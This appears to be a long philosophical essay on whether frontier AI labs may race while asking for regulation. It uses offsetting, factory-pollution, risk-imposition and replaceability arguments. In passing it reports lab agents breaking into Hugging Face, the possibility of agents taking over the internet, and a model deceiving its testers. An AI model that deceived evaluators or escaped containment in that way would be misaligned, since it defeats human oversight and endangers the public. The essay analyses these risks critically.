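Broome softens his strict conclusion by allowing people to offset their emissions by pairing an act that adds greenhouse gas with one that reduces it. An average American, who emits more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, could currently offset this for about $210, according to *Carbon Offsetting* (2022). The article rejects the view that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting.

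In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) ask the narrower question of when such a pair of actions imposes no excessive risk. They imagine a man who goes boating upstream of a town. His boat releases 100 units of a toxin into the river, which on its own adds one expected death from cancer downstream. The table gives three ways he might try to make up for this, as Berkey restates them in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*.

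| What the boater does besides boating | What Barry and Cullity compare the result with | Toxin added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a machine that removes 100 units | The river if he had done neither | 0 |
| Removes 100 units that the town had already paid him to remove | The river if he had done only the paid work | 100 |
| Pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units | The river if neither man had gone boating | 100 |

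Only the man who runs the machine of his own accord has cancelled the risk. If the town has paid him to remove the toxin, he owes it that work anyway. If he pays Ned to stay at home, he has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own. Barry and Cullity therefore think that planting trees, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, can make one's own emissions permissible, but that giving people cleaner cooking stoves, which reduces their emissions, generally can't.

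Orri Stefánsson objected that even planting trees helps different people from those the emissions harm. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, reply by describing a lottery in which one person will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before someone draws a ball, you probably change who loses, but you don't raise anyone's chance of losing. They argue that emitting and planting enough trees at the right time is similar, because nobody can tell in advance who will gain or lose. Polluting one river and cleaning another is different, because we know which town is now in more danger.

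Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, warns that a delay between emitting and offsetting can increase the risk. Barry and Cullity calculate that the increase is small. Broome's figure of six months of lost life assumes that emissions stay in the air for over 1,000 years. If offsetting lags a year behind, each year's emissions do about one year's harm instead of a thousand, and the expected loss of life falls to roughly four hours. All this assumes that the offsets are real, but Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026), in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*, point to mounting evidence against many of the credits on sale.

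Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity object too strongly to paying Ned. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, removing 100 units costs $100, and Ned will stay at home for $50. If the boater spends $100 on the machine, both men go boating and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on removing toxin, it ends up with 1,050. The town should prefer the second option, but Barry and Cullity's view forbids it and permits the first, which is more dangerous. Berkey proposes that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to remove all his own toxin, but may spend it however best protects the town.

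This seems an improvement, and it is still demanding. Berkey argues that offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them, so an emitter who pays today's price profits from other people's wrongdoing. She should pay what offsets would cost if everyone who ought to buy them did. Murphy thought that my duty to help should not become more demanding because other people fail to do their part. On Berkey's view, their failures also shouldn't make my duty not to endanger people less demanding.

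A lab would find it hard to offset its risks on either view. It gets no credit for containing its own models, because it already owes the public that work, just as the boater owes the town the work it has paid for. Giving rivals a better way to contain their agents would be valuable, but it is like handing out cleaner stoves. The closest thing to the machine in the river would be paying to secure hospitals, banks and power grids against attack by any agent, which would help the same people the lab endangers. But nobody has a unit for measuring whether the lab has removed as much risk as it added. And while a year's delay hardly matters for a gas that does its damage over centuries, it could matter a great deal here if Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of agents might take over the internet.

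Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that paying Ned would not make the boater's trip permissible if the river had no machine. A lab that says it has displaced a more reckless competitor is making the same kind of claim as a boater who has paid Ned. It would have to show that its presence makes the public safer, not merely that the danger now comes from someone else.

### The factory that asks for limits

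Companies asked for limits on their own industries long before the AI labs did. In 2015, six European oil and gas companies, including BP and Shell, called on governments to put a price on carbon emissions while they continued to produce oil and gas. Most of the harm from their fuel occurs when customers burn it, so a company that pollutes directly is an easier case to start with.

Suppose a factory discharges solvent into the river above a town, and some people who drink the water fall ill. The owner asks parliament to ban such discharges, but says he can't afford a filter until it does, because his competitors would undercut him. We would want parliament to pass the ban, but we would also think the owner was wronging the people downstream, even though he supports it. Most of us wouldn't judge someone who drives for pleasure on Sundays while campaigning for a fuel tax in the same way.

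The size of his share explains much of the difference. His solvent is enough to make people ill on its own, so he can't use Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. A coal-fired power station is an intermediate case, because its carbon dioxide mixes with everyone else's and we can't trace a particular flood to it. But a station that emits 10 million tonnes in a year emits as much as nearly 9,000 people would in 80 years at 14 tonnes a year each. By Nolt's estimate, that much carbon dioxide would cause the suffering or death of nearly 9,000 people. At that scale it is hard to believe that the station harms nobody.

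A frontier lab is more like the factory than the power station because it can do harm on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any contribution from Anthropic or Google. A lab's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it might do. Unlike a single motorist, who can't warm the planet alone, a small company with one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

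The possibility of offsetting matters for the factory too. If the owner could fit a filter for the price of a company car, his competitors' conduct would hardly excuse him for waiting. If a filter would bankrupt him, he has a stronger excuse, though the people who are ill could still object. A lab's precautions also vary in how much they burden it. Checking that a test environment has no connection to the internet takes little effort compared with giving up a new model, so competition is a much weaker excuse for skipping the check than for going ahead with the model.

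A polluter may also pressure others to pollute. One person's Sunday drive doesn't force her neighbours to drive, but a factory that saves money by dumping solvent can lower its prices until cleaner factories have to either dump too or close. An owner who dumped first has a weaker excuse than one who held out until he was nearly bankrupt, because the first owner helped create the competition he complains about. Similarly, a lab that releases the most capable model has less claim to be a victim of the race than one trying to catch up. This difference affects blame more than harm, since the solvent makes people equally ill whichever factory dumped it first.

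Finally, it may be unreasonable to ask people to give up emissions they can't meet their basic needs without. The philosopher Henry Shue called these subsistence emissions and distinguished them from luxury emissions. It would be unfair to tell a family to stop heating its home while it waits for the government to build a cleaner grid. The power company can make a similar argument on behalf of its customers, because a hospital would lose its electricity if the coal-fired station closed tonight. That is a good reason to allow the company time, but it doesn't excuse building a second coal-fired station while asking for a law against them.

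A lab whose customers depend on its existing models can fairly say that it shouldn't switch everything off tomorrow. But training and running a more capable model that it doesn't know how to control is more like building the second station. The lab might answer that the new model could help cure diseases, and that people would die if it were delayed. This could be an important reason to go on, but it would apply just as much if every rival had already stopped. It supports the claim that the benefits outweigh the danger, not the claim that a lab may race because others are racing.

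The factory case also shows that the critic should revise her argument. She first said that a conditional cooperator may wait because he only withholds a contribution. This can't explain why the Sunday driver may wait, if she may, since her car adds to the hazard. A better explanation is that a person may wait if she is withholding aid, if she adds only a negligible amount to the danger or cancels what she adds, or if it would be unreasonable to ask her to stop. The factory owner meets none of these conditions as long as his solvent makes people ill and he could stop discharging it at a tolerable cost.

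On that account, the climate comparison holds for a lab's smallest and most diffuse contributions, such as publishing a minor technique that advances the whole field by a day. It also justifies giving a lab some time to withdraw a service people have come to need. It fails for a new and more capable model that could seriously harm outsiders on its own and that the lab can't reliably contain. A lab that runs such a model, like the factory owner, may ask for a law but isn't entitled to wait for it.

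## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

The factory owner has already made people ill. The labs' agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but the critic worries most about a catastrophe that kills millions of people or everyone, which may never happen. She therefore has to show that a lab can wrong people merely by exposing them to that risk.

It is hard to say which risks we may impose on people who have not agreed to them. Whenever I drive to work, there is a small chance that I will kill a pedestrian, so if every imposed chance of death violated a right, nobody would be allowed to drive. But some imposed risks must violate rights. Otherwise I could load one chamber of a revolver, spin the cylinder, point it at a sleeping stranger and pull the trigger, and I would have done nothing wrong as long as the gun didn't fire. An account of risk has to explain the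 difference between these cases. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that few philosophers have tried to say which risks are compatible with people's rights, and that their answers remain sketches.

The size of a risk can't fully explain whether it is wrong to impose it. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one in six chance of killing the patient if the patient has agreed to it and would otherwise die. But I may not aim a revolver at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun, even if only one of its million chambers is loaded.

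The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that in many technical fields "risk" now means expected harm. We could use this measure to permit any act whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, but *Risk Ethics* points out two problems with that rule. It lets a large enough gain to one person justify any loss to another, so if a crowd enjoyed watching the roulette enough, the rule would favour pulling the trigger. It also ignores the difference between endangering myself and endangering you.

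### Rights against being put at risk

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson considers two ways of extending our rights against harm to cover risk. Under the Risk Thesis, we have a claim against any risk of harm that others impose on us. My neighbour would then have a complaint whenever I lit my gas stove, because there is a tiny chance it will explode. Under the High-Risk Thesis, we have a claim only against high risks. What counts as high presumably depends on the harm, since a 1% chance is trivial for a bruise but not for death. On this thesis, a lab violates people's rights if it builds a system that has, say, a 10% chance of killing everyone, but not if it tests a weak model in a sealed environment. However, we can't tell from the thesis where the line falls between those cases, or what is wrong with the revolver that has a million chambers.

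Robert Nozick doubted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a theory of natural rights could draw a principled line between the risks people may impose on others and those they may not. He asked instead when other people may prohibit a risky activity and whom they must compensate. If people could run any risk as long as they paid those they hurt, everyone would live in fear, including the many who were never hurt and so never compensated. A community may therefore ban some risky activities outright.

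Nozick thought a ban could be unfair too. If we forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, although he might never have had an accident, we should compensate him for the disadvantage he bears for our safety, for example by paying for taxis. Nozick limited this duty to bans on activities that almost everyone engages in and that matter in ordinary life. We would owe nothing to someone we stopped from playing Russian roulette with others or from using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process.

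Training a frontier model is much closer to the manufacturing process than to driving, so on Nozick's view the public could stop a lab without compensating it. That matters for the level-playing-field defence, because a rule that also binds a lab's rivals protects the lab's market position, and the public doesn't owe it that protection. However, Nozick's principle is about what others may forbid, so it doesn't settle whether the lab acts wrongly before anyone has forbidden anything.

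### Risks that never turn into harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argues that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm. A lottery ticket has value before the draw even if it doesn't win, and a chance of death similarly makes a person worse off even if he survives. On her view, a lab that imposes a real chance of catastrophe has already harmed everyone alive, so a critic can object to that harm before any catastrophe happens.

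Others, including Stephen Perry, deny that a risk is itself a harm. When the gun doesn't fire, the sleeping stranger's life goes exactly as it would have gone if I had stayed at home. Perhaps he was never in danger, because the cylinder had already stopped at an empty chamber and I didn't know it.

The first nuclear test raises the same problem on a much larger scale. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in their report they called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. It would be odd to say that the test harmed the whole world in this respect. But the physicists didn't know it was safe, and whether they were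 entitled to go ahead depends on the evidence they had. The same must be true of a lab that runs a model that looks dangerous but turns out to be harmless.

John Oberdiek's account fits this better. He thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them, because it takes away safe options. If I lay traps across a field, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you never step on one. Someone who fears a reckless driver can take another road, but nobody can move out of reach of an AI system that might kill everyone. But my gas stove also makes my neighbour's flat very slightly less safe, so Oberdiek still has to say which risks we can justify to the people who bear them.

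### Risk as part of a fair system

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition. Drivers endanger each other, but they can all get to work, and ambulances and deliveries reach people who don't drive. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger doesn't meet it, because the stranger gets nothing from the game and isn't part of a system in which he and the player expose each other to risk.

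Some of what labs do could meet Hansson's condition. People who use chatbots accept some bad answers in return for useful ones, and with decent liability rules this might be fair. The risk of catastrophe is much harder to defend. A farmer who has never used a model would die in a catastrophe along with the lab's shareholders, but she imposes no comparable risk on them and has no share in the profits. Large total benefits aren't enough, since the system has to benefit her.

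There is also hardly any system while each lab sets its own limits. Binding rules could help create one by fixing how much danger a lab may impose and what it owes in return. This supports the labs' request for rules but also counts against racing in the meantime, because a lab that races imposes the risk without the arrangement that might have made it acceptable.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

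The same risk can seem much larger when we count expected deaths than when we consider each person's chance of dying. Suppose a lab's next project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and will otherwise harm nobody. The expected death toll is 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, but each person's risk of being killed by the project is 1%.

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible if we could justify it to each person it affects. They usually compare individual complaints rather than adding them together, so they don't rely on the figure of 80 million. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by the losses people suffer afterwards.

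If we judge the project after a catastrophe, by what each person has lost, it seems indefensible, because everyone would be dead and nobody would have a benefit to weigh against that loss. But the same test would seem to rule out driving, because some people are sure to die on the roads this year, and each of them will lose far more than any driver gains from a trip.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks we may choose the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because it offers every child better prospects.

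This view seems to permit too much. Suppose we could develop a vaccine only by performing fatal experiments on a few children chosen by lottery. Before the lottery, each child would have better prospects with the plan than without it. Frick rules this out by requiring us to justify each stage of a plan to every person as things stand at that stage. After the lottery, we can't justify the experiment to a child who has been chosen.

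A lab doesn't need to sacrifice anyone it can identify in advance, so its project might pass this part of Frick's test. But the test also means that the lab can't rely on a judgement it made at the start. If a monitoring tool raises an alert during a run, the lab needs a new justification for continuing, even if the run looked safe enough when it began.

James Lenman, who also judges risks by people's prospects beforehand, pays more attention to how the person imposing the risk behaves. Drivers can justify the risk they impose to a pedestrian because they have a good reason to drive and take reasonable precautions not to hit her. A lab that skipped an easy safety check could not offer this justification, even if the chance of disaster was small.

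The vaccine also differs from the lab's project in how the deaths are distributed. About 1,000 children die and the rest live, whereas the project will kill either nobody or everyone. The 80 million is an average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some people may find the lab's gamble fairer because nobody survives at the expense of those who die. But if the project goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

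Looking only at each person's prospects also leaves out the number of people at risk. A 1% chance of death is the same for me whether I face it alone or with everyone else, but a lab surely needs a stronger reason to impose it on 8 billion people than on one. Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to very strange conclusions. That is a fair reason to be cautious about relying on the calculation at one in a million, but a much weaker one at 1%.

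### A published limit on risk

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, suggests that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

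The table spreads two ten-year risks evenly over the decade and compares them with the limit for the public. One is the invented 1% chance. The other is 10%, and Evan Hubinger thinks the danger from AI is higher than that.

| | Risk to each person per year | Expected deaths per year among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| A 1% chance over ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | About 8 million |
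| A 10% chance over ten years | About 1 in 95 | About 84 million |

The invented risk is ten times the limit, and Hubinger's figure is more than a hundred times as high as the limit. His estimate is for AI as a whole, so we can't attribute all of it to one lab. *The reply that a rival would create the same danger* discusses how much a single lab adds.

Even the first row looks far too permissive if everyone faces the same disaster together. The Executive designed that limit for people living near a particular site. Its separate test for large accidents treats one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The invented catastrophe is about five times as likely as that and would kill 160 million times as many people.

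These limits are guidelines, and they work best for plants whose failures engineers have studied for decades. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so a lab's decision is an extreme case of a decision under uncertainty, where we don't know the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these from decisions under risk, where we do know the probabilities, and classes almost all real decisions as decisions under uncertainty.

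*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that for outsiders, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the danger. Suppose a lab's tests put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the tests are worthless and the real figure is 10%. That possibility alone adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a hundred times the lab's figure. One reason to take it seriously, which Häggström gives, is that a capable model might deceive the people testing it.

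### How people inside the labs describe the danger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

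Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before he had earned any of its shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that people would cut corners as the pressure increased.

Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply to Coxon, saying Coxon was right about the belief. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally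 more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. In its August assessment, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as low, although with less confidence than before. Hubinger agreed that present models pose little risk but said he feared a superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

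Coxon and Hubinger disagree about how soon the danger will arrive and whether the labs are behaving well. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, whereas Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts, but Coxon called the company's decision to enter the race a "hubristic gamble".

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, given what he gave up. But the employees who post about extinction may not be typical of their colleagues. Their estimates are personal judgements, yet they are enough to create a duty to justify the risk to the people exposed to it.

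### The reply that everyone stands to gain

A lab's best justification is that the people it endangers also stand to benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, he argues, refusing to build it is dangerous too. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark soon summarised the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026).

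Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it, if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the same reasoning would allow a risk of up to 33%.

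In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A reader of the paper pointed out that, under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. If nobody knew who would survive, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept this deal, so a gain in life expectancy can't be enough to justify a risk.

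Never building superintelligence is also the wrong alternative for judging a race, because a lab could build it more slowly. Bostrom considers this as well. Let *p* be the present chance of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best time to wait, in years, is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

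or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a 10% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula says to launch at once. If the risk halves each year instead, it says to wait about a year and a half, by which time the risk is 3.4%. These rates of progress are invented, but Amodei believes that one or two more years would reduce the risk enormously, according to Infobae. If he is right, Bostrom's formula may well favour slowing down.

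The formula also overstates how many people would die because of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives. So even if superintelligence would end all other deaths immediately, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die during it, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

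Bostrom's more elaborate models usually recommend reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, although he warns that present leads are short. He also stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and it doesn't show that competition makes AI development safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between countries encourages them to neglect safety and could cause humanity to lose control of its future. Even if people need advanced AI, they may still object to a developer rushing to beat its rivals.

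### Consent, compensation and who decides

The patient also chooses the operation herself, and the people exposed to AI have made no such choice.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Refusing may be a mistake about their own interests, but that alone would not justify imposing the risk on them, just as a surgeon may not operate on a sleeping patient who has not consented merely because the operation would be good for her.

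Medical consent is hard to extend to the whole world because it gives each patient a veto. If everyone could veto every project that endangered them, there would be no new power stations or railways. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent from a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which well-informed voters have had the chance to debate the danger. Nothing like this has happened. Using a chatbot isn't consent either, since a person who stops using it remains just as exposed to a catastrophe.

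A majority's consent would still leave some people facing a risk they had rejected. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A vote would at least give both groups a say in how to resolve this conflict, though it wouldn't remove it.

Compensation can't replace consent if the catastrophe kills everyone, since no one would be left to pay or receive it. Paying people in advance isn't realistic either, because even if each person accepted only $1,000 for bearing the hypothetical 1% risk, the total would be $8 trillion. Compensation could work for smaller disasters. According to Infobae, Amodei thinks a swarm of agents that took over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A lab could insure itself against part of that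 or set money aside, and if it does neither, it leaves its victims to bear the loss.

Someone also has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them. When several labs race, each may stay within its own limit while the total risk far exceeds what any of them would accept.

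The people running labs may also be unusually willing to gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A director who also expects wealth and fame from success has a further reason to go ahead that the farmer lacks. Coxon objected that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its staff messaging service. Even if the gamble is a good one, the people who stand to gain most shouldn't alone decide whether everyone else takes part.

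## The reply that a rival would create the same danger

The people a lab endangers have not agreed to the risk, but the lab may reply that they would face much the same risk if it stopped, because its rivals would build similar systems. Defenders of safety-minded labs say this distinguishes racing from murder. They argue that a murderer who changes his mind spares his victim, but if one lab stops, another may still cause the same catastrophe.

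Critics answer that murder victims can be in that position too. Suppose several people are planning to kill Bob. I may not kill him first, even if my method is slightly less likely to work than theirs. A defender can reply that no lab is trying to kill anyone, so a better comparison is a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal illness. The surgeon creates a new risk of death but lowers the patient's overall risk. Critics will point out that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the labs don't have consent from the people they endanger.

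Neither comparison settles the matter. Our reaction to Bob's case may depend on my wanting him dead, and the surgeon's case assumes that the operation makes the patient safer, while a lab would have to prove the same about its own work. But both sides can agree that if only one lab could cause the catastrophe, it would be reckless to go on, because it could remove the danger by stopping. So the reply depends on what the rivals would do and on how much their conduct matters morally.

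### Total risk and a lab's own share of it

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a certain lab stays out of frontier development. If the lab joins and its example improves safety practice elsewhere, the chance falls to 9%. If it joins and makes everyone hurry, the chance rises to 11%. In both cases, 3 percentage points of the risk come from its own models and the rest comes from other labs, since the catastrophe can happen only once.

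| | Total risk | Through the lab's own models | Through other labs' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab stays out | 10% | 0 | 10 points |
| It joins and improves practice | 9% | 3 points | 6 points |
| It joins and speeds everyone up | 11% | 3 points | 8 points |

Whether the lab would be doing the harm in a catastrophe doesn't depend on whether it raises the total risk. The lab lowers the total if it improves practice and raises it if it speeds everyone up. In either case, if one of its own models escapes and kills people, the lab has done that harm, for the same reasons that OpenAI harmed Hugging Face.

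The table also shows how much of the lab's risk the replaceability argument could apply to. If the lab speeds everyone up, 2 of its 3 points replace risk that would have come from its rivals, and 1 point is new. The lab can't say that someone else would have created that new point. If it improves practice, its 3 points replace 4 that would have come from its rivals.

A lab that lowers the total risk may still cause the catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, the chance that the lab's own model caused it is 3 in 9 if the lab had improved practice, but only 3 in 11 if it had sped everyone up. So we can't tell whether a lab raised the total risk from whose model caused the catastrophe.

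It is hard to accept either that only total risk matters or that only what the lab itself does matters. On the first view, the lab should join if joining improves practice and stay out if it speeds everyone up, and it wouldn't matter if all of a 9% total risk came from the lab's own models. On the second view, the lab should stay out in both cases, even if joining would reduce the total from 10% to 3%.

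A less extreme view gives extra weight to the risk from the lab's own models. If each point of that risk counts double, joining and improving practice scores 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, which is worse than the 10 for staying out. Joining is better only if a point of the lab's own risk counts for less than one and a third points of its rivals' risk. Most people who think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it would probably give the lab's own risk more weight than that.

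But they don't have to apply the weight here. Charlotte Unruh limits the constraint against doing harm to behaviour that increases someone's risk, and if the total falls to 9%, everyone's risk falls. MacAskill and Mogensen's ambulance that can't brake is a difficulty for this limit, because using the ambulance seems wrong even if it makes everyone in town safer. *How much competition can excuse* considers whether a lower total risk could justify taking part.

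We don't know the real numbers. Hubinger's estimate doesn't show how many points of the risk come from Anthropic's models, or whether the total would be higher or lower without the company.

### What the lab compares itself with

A lab that claims to lower the risk needs a baseline. In the example, the baseline is the 10% risk that remains if the lab stays out and its rivals carry on. A lab that brings the risk down to 9% has made the public safer by one percentage point compared with that baseline. We could instead compare the 9% with the risk in a world where no lab races, which might be 1%. On that comparison, the labs have together made the public less safe by eight percentage points.

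Each baseline helps answer a reasonable question. A director deciding what to do tomorrow needs to know what will happen if she stays out, and she can't assume that her rivals will stop. But a member of the public who asks what the industry has done to her isn't making that decision, so she has no reason to take any lab's racing as given. Barry and Cullity used a baseline of this kind when they denied that the boater who paid Ned to stay at home had cancelled the risk he imposed.

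It also matters whether the comparison starts today or before the lab opened. Suppose the risk was 7% before the lab opened, and its early successes attracted investors and competitors until the risk reached 10%. If the lab closes today, those competitors will remain and the risk will stay at 10%. If it stays open and improves practice, the risk will fall to 9%. The lab can truthfully say that closing now would make the public less safe, even though the public would have been safer if the lab had never opened.

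A lab that helped start the race may have good reason not to leave it now, but this doesn't show that it was right to enter. Similarly, someone who accidentally sets fire to a house should stay and help put it out, but he can't claim to have done the owner a favour. Amodei's comparison of Anthropic with a world without the company is fair only if it counts the competitors and investment that Anthropic's success brought in.

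### A job that someone else will take

Philosophers have discussed replaceability mainly through cases in which someone is offered a morally objectionable job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who has young children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes this research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue it more zealously.

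A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would benefit and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams disagrees. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. If George must abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful, he loses his integrity, because his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

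George's case gives some support to the view that a person may refuse to take part in something bad even if his refusal makes the outcome slightly worse. It doesn't show that everyone must refuse or that a chemist who took the job would deserve blame. The objection in his case also rests on his own commitments, whereas the critic of the labs is concerned about the people the labs endanger. Those people would have the same complaint against a chemist who had no scruples about the work.

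The philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist in much the same position in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He observes that the excuse would cover almost any atrocity, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thinks the excuse is hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

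David Lyons argued that it doesn't help to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same, because we have to describe fully what everyone would be doing. The scientist is accepting a job working on chemical weapons that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position accepted, the same number of people would be making weapons.

Glover prefers to look for side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can do useful research instead, which the other candidate might not have done if left free. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits that side effects won't always count against the job, since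 the scientist might have no influence, a large family to support and no other prospects.

A leading lab's refusal is likely to have larger side effects than George's. Glover contrasts ordinary people with Bertrand Russell, whose decision to break with everyone else could matter a great deal. If a company worth many billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments and employees at other labs would notice. Some of the side effects might be bad, since the company's staff and customers could move to less careful rivals.

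Glover separates the question of blame from the question of permission. We may admire someone who refuses to take part in evil and still think he made the wrong decision, because his refusal left other people worse off. Glover doubts that harmful acts are worse than equally harmful omissions, so he would reject the critic's main assumption. But the critic can still use his distinction between judging people and judging acts. A director who honestly believes she is lowering the risk deserves less blame than one who uses that belief as a pretext, but her honesty doesn't lower the risk.

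Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. A political strategist who smears her candidate's opponent might say that someone else would do it if she didn't, or that someone else would do it more viciously. Applbaum thinks the first claim might be true but doesn't justify much. The second would justify much more, but he thinks it is false, and it doesn't follow from the first.

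Labs can easily make the same mistake. Evidence that rivals would carry on supports the claim that the risk will be about 10% whatever the lab does, but not the claim that it will be 10% without the lab and 9% with it. To support the second claim, the lab would need evidence that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it, and that the benefit of its care exceeds the harm of speeding them up.

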